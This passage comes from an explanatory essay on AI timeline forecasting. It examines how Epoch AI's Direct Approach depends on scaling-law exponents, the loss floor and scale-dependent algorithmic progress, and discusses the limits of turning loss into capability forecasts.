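2. A perfect judge who starts with even odds needs odds of nine to one to be 90 percent sure. That takes ln 9, or about 2.2 nats of evidence, and so roughly 2.2/(L − E) tokens.
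3. A human judge uses the evidence less efficiently and needs more tokens, by a "slowdown" factor.
4. The forecaster chooses how long a text must pass as human, works out the excess loss this requires, and uses the scaling law to find the compute.

The post *A proposed method for forecasting TAI* explains that the target has to be slightly above E because reaching E itself would take infinite compute.

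Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* puts the median slowdown at 53. Its 80 percent interval for text length, based on the length of a scientific paper, runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. With a slowdown of 53 and a length of 21,000 tokens, near the middle of that interval on a log scale, the required excess loss is about 2.2 × 53/21,000, or 0.0055 nats. This is a thirteenth of the excess at Llama 3's budget, and reaching it on the refitted Chinchilla frontier takes about 8 × 10^31 FLOP.

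Epoch AI's model estimates a date by combining a distribution of such requirements with projections of spending, hardware and algorithmic progress. Because there may be more efficient ways to automate a task than imitating people, the model treats the requirement as a soft upper bound and shifts the distribution downwards. The published output gives a median date of 2029 for transformative AI and a 57 percent chance of it by 2030. Epoch AI presents these numbers as the result of extrapolating trends, not as its authors' overall view.

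### How the exponent and the floor move the date

Lowering the exponent from 0.178 to 0.15, with the excess loss at Chinchilla's budget held fixed, raises the compute required in this example about 34-fold. Replacing all the refitted constants with Hoffmann and colleagues' original ones instead raises it about 170-fold, to 1.4 × 10^34 FLOP, although both sets of constants come from the same experiments.

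Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* made the same comparison with a notebook version of the full model, which has somewhat different assumptions. Switching from the original constants to the refitted ones lowered the median compute requirement from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP, moved the median date for transformative AI from 2054 to 2044, and raised the chance of it arriving by 2030 from 10 to 19 percent. Including the five unusual runs that Besiroglu and colleagues left out of their fit raises the data exponent from 0.37 to 0.45 and makes the forecast even earlier.

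The exponent also magnifies uncertainty in the forecast's other inputs. If a text has to pass as human for ten times as many tokens, the excess loss must be ten times smaller, which takes 10^(1/η) times the compute. For an exponent η of 0.178, that is 5.6 orders of magnitude more. Convergence Analysis found that a tenfold increase in the required length moved the interactive model's median from 2033 to 2057. Barnett and Besiroglu consider this length an even larger source of uncertainty than the scaling law.

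Epoch AI allows for error in the exponents by giving α and β a standard deviation of 0.05 each. But if the model draws the exponents independently of the coefficients, it repeats the rounding problem on a larger scale. Changing β by 0.05 while holding B fixed changes the data penalty at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens about fourfold, and the experiments rule out an error that large. The forecast would then include uncertainty about present losses that does not exist, along with the uncertainty about the future slope.

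Uncertainty in the floor is a more basic problem. The required excess loss of 0.0055 nats is about a fifth of the floor's standard error of 0.03. The three Chinchilla curves with floors of 1.76, 1.82 and 1.88 nearly coincide at 10^20 FLOP, but the compute required is 1.3 × 10^33 FLOP with the lowest floor and 5 × 10^30 with the highest.

All three calculations assume that the floor is the true unpredictability of text, but a comment on *A proposed method for forecasting AI* argues that a fitted floor is only the limit for one architecture, training method and dataset. If text were 0.03 nats more predictable than the floor suggests, even a model with unlimited compute could be distinguished from human text after about 3,900 tokens, so no compute budget would be enough.

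Some evidence suggests that the floor is a property of the data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* fitted floors close to 1.9 for both Transformers and LSTMs trained on the same text. But those runs were too small to reveal a difference of a few thousandths of a nat.

Epoch AI's published median has also moved for reasons unrelated to the loss law. The median year was 2036 when *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* described the model, and later revisions changed the model's assumptions about investment and algorithmic progress.

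### Algorithmic progress that depends on scale

Forecasting timelines requires a rate of algorithmic progress, because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given loss. The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95 percent interval roughly 5 to 14 months), a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency per year.

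Their main model keeps the scaling exponents fixed, so a year of progress cuts the compute needed by the same fraction at every scale. Variants with changing exponents predicted the data almost as well, with an R² of 0.88 to 0.91 against about 0.91 for the main model, so they could not tell from the historical data whether new methods had lowered the curve or made it steeper.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested this directly by training LSTMs and Transformers with up to 29 million parameters, tuning the learning rate for each design. Loss above a floor of 1.9 fell as C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for modern Transformers. For an early-style Transformer without four later improvements, the exponent was −0.089, so most of the change in slope came with the Transformer itself.

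Setting the two fitted laws equal gives the compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer:

39.7·C_LSTM^(−0.067) = 86.2·C_T^(−0.093), so C_LSTM ∝ C_T^1.39

A tenfold increase in compute improves a Transformer as much as a 24-fold increase improves an LSTM. The Transformer's compute advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in its compute, even without further innovation. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at an excess loss of 3.4 nats and 29-fold at 2.5 nats.

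Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical large compute budget in 2023, the estimated total gain is 3,360-fold. Switching to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, dividing compute better between parameters and tokens for 3.7, and all the other innovations for 2.6.

### What this does to a yearly rate

If gains depend on scale, the yearly rate of progress does too. At 2023 budgets, the 3,360-fold gain over 11 years comes to about 2.1-fold per year. At 10^16 FLOP, the same study estimates a gain of only about 20-fold over the same period, or 1.3-fold per year.

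The rate also depends on the baseline. The study considers a series of ever-larger Transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, which activate only part of the network for each token. It calculates that their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 percent per year. It assumes a constant twofold advantage over ordinary Transformers, so the growth rate relative to that baseline is zero.

Using figures from an earlier version of the study, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew historically, but would have doubled only about every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Forethought concludes that capping training compute would hold back AI more than the usual rate implies. It also expects efforts to slow algorithmic research to be less effective if training runs keep growing, because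 larger experiments make scale-dependent improvements easier to find.

The Direct Approach multiplies physical compute by an efficiency factor that depends only on the year. If much of the past efficiency gain came from growing compute, a forecaster cannot project the two separately, because a slowdown in spending would also slow measured algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes a similar simplification for benchmark performance. Its appendix explains that if new methods change the slope, the gain at a given compute budget could be much larger when that budget is large, but it leaves measuring this to future work.

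The evidence for scale dependence also comes from small experiments. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP and that the difference in slope may itself change with scale. The Transformer exponent of 0.093 is about half the refitted Chinchilla value. Different text and tokenization may explain part of this gap, but the gap is still a reason not to assume that slopes from such small runs hold at five orders of magnitude more compute.

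Tuning could also have affected the result. The study acknowledges that researchers have spent far more effort on scaling Transformers than on scaling LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

A separate experiment gives indirect evidence that progress is slow at small scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models on different combinations of model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They measured the compute needed to reach a given score on ten fairly easy benchmarks and found a joint improvement of 1.57-fold per year. Over the whole period, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain. They warn that their runs may be too small to show gains that appear at scale, but they also expect careful data selection to matter less for large models. Their results could therefore understate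 or overstate progress at larger scale.

### From loss to capability

Even a perfect loss forecast would not tell us how accurately a model will perform a given task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested the usual way of converting average loss into accuracy, which is to fit an S-shaped curve for each task. When given the true future loss, this method's predictions were still wrong by 3.56 percentage points on average across 66 tasks. The error was about four times as high for model families not used in the fit as for new runs of familiar models.

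Part of the problem is that average loss combines easy and hard tokens, so two models can have the same average while being good at different things. Also, as models scale, accuracy rises steadily on some tasks, levels off on others, and falls on a few. Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict accuracy from a model's earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens, which reduced the average error to 1.99 points. A version given only the earlier scores did better on eight of ten task groups than one also given the average loss.

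The S-shaped curve can also magnify or hide an exponent error. Suppose accuracy on a four-choice test rises from 25 to 100 percent as the loss falls, along a curve with a steepness of 10 per nat. At Llama 3's budget, an exponent 0.05 too low could cause a loss error of 0.043 nats. That error changes the predicted accuracy by about 8 points in the middle of the curve, but makes almost no difference near either end.

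Predicting benchmark accuracy directly from compute, without first predicting the loss, may work better. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a simple power law in compute describes the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks and extrapolates better than the two-step method. This removes one source of error, but the direct law also has a fitted exponent, which may not have reached its asymptotic value.

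The Direct Approach infers capability from low loss, without using benchmarks. Barnett and Besiroglu point out that a model can be capable without reaching that loss, just as a program can play excellent Go without playing like a person. Their method can therefore overestimate the compute needed for a useful ability even if the loss forecast is exact.

### Short extrapolations and frequent refitting

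Developers can reply that they rarely extrapolate so far. They train a larger model, refit the curve and plan the next model. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* similarly says performance should be relatively predictable in the short term.

The arithmetic supports this reply. Over one decade of compute, an exponent error of 0.05 changes the predicted excess loss by 12 percent, which is about 0.009 nats at Llama 3's budget. The same error in ξ makes the model 12 percent too large or too small and wastes about half a percent of the compute. Developers have also checked forecasts over wider ranges of compute, with good results. A slowly drifting exponent does little harm when developers are choosing the size of the next model, predicting its loss or noticing that a training run has gone wrong.

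If the true exponent is falling, however, refitting does not make the errors cancel, because a line fitted to past runs is always slightly too steep and every new forecast is too optimistic. Each error is small because the developer starts again from a measured loss, whereas a single forecast of the next eight decades has no new measurements to correct it.

This leaves timeline forecasts exposed to extrapolation error. In the example above, the target is more than six orders of magnitude beyond Llama 3's compute budget. Forecasters can revise the date as larger runs finish, but decisions already made using today's date are subject to the full error in today's extrapolation.

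In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues study how to train when compute is plentiful but text is limited. They compare training methods by their asymptotes, the losses that fitted scaling laws predict as model size goes to infinity, instead of by the loss at any particular budget. Testing a law on slightly larger models cannot check its asymptote, and laws with different asymptotes can fit the same runs.

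Small experiments can also lead developers to reject a method before testing it at scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* notes that an innovation that makes the curve steeper may offer only a modest gain in a small test, or even look worse than the existing method. Refitting improves forecasts for the method a laboratory has chosen but provides no data on the methods the laboratory abandoned.
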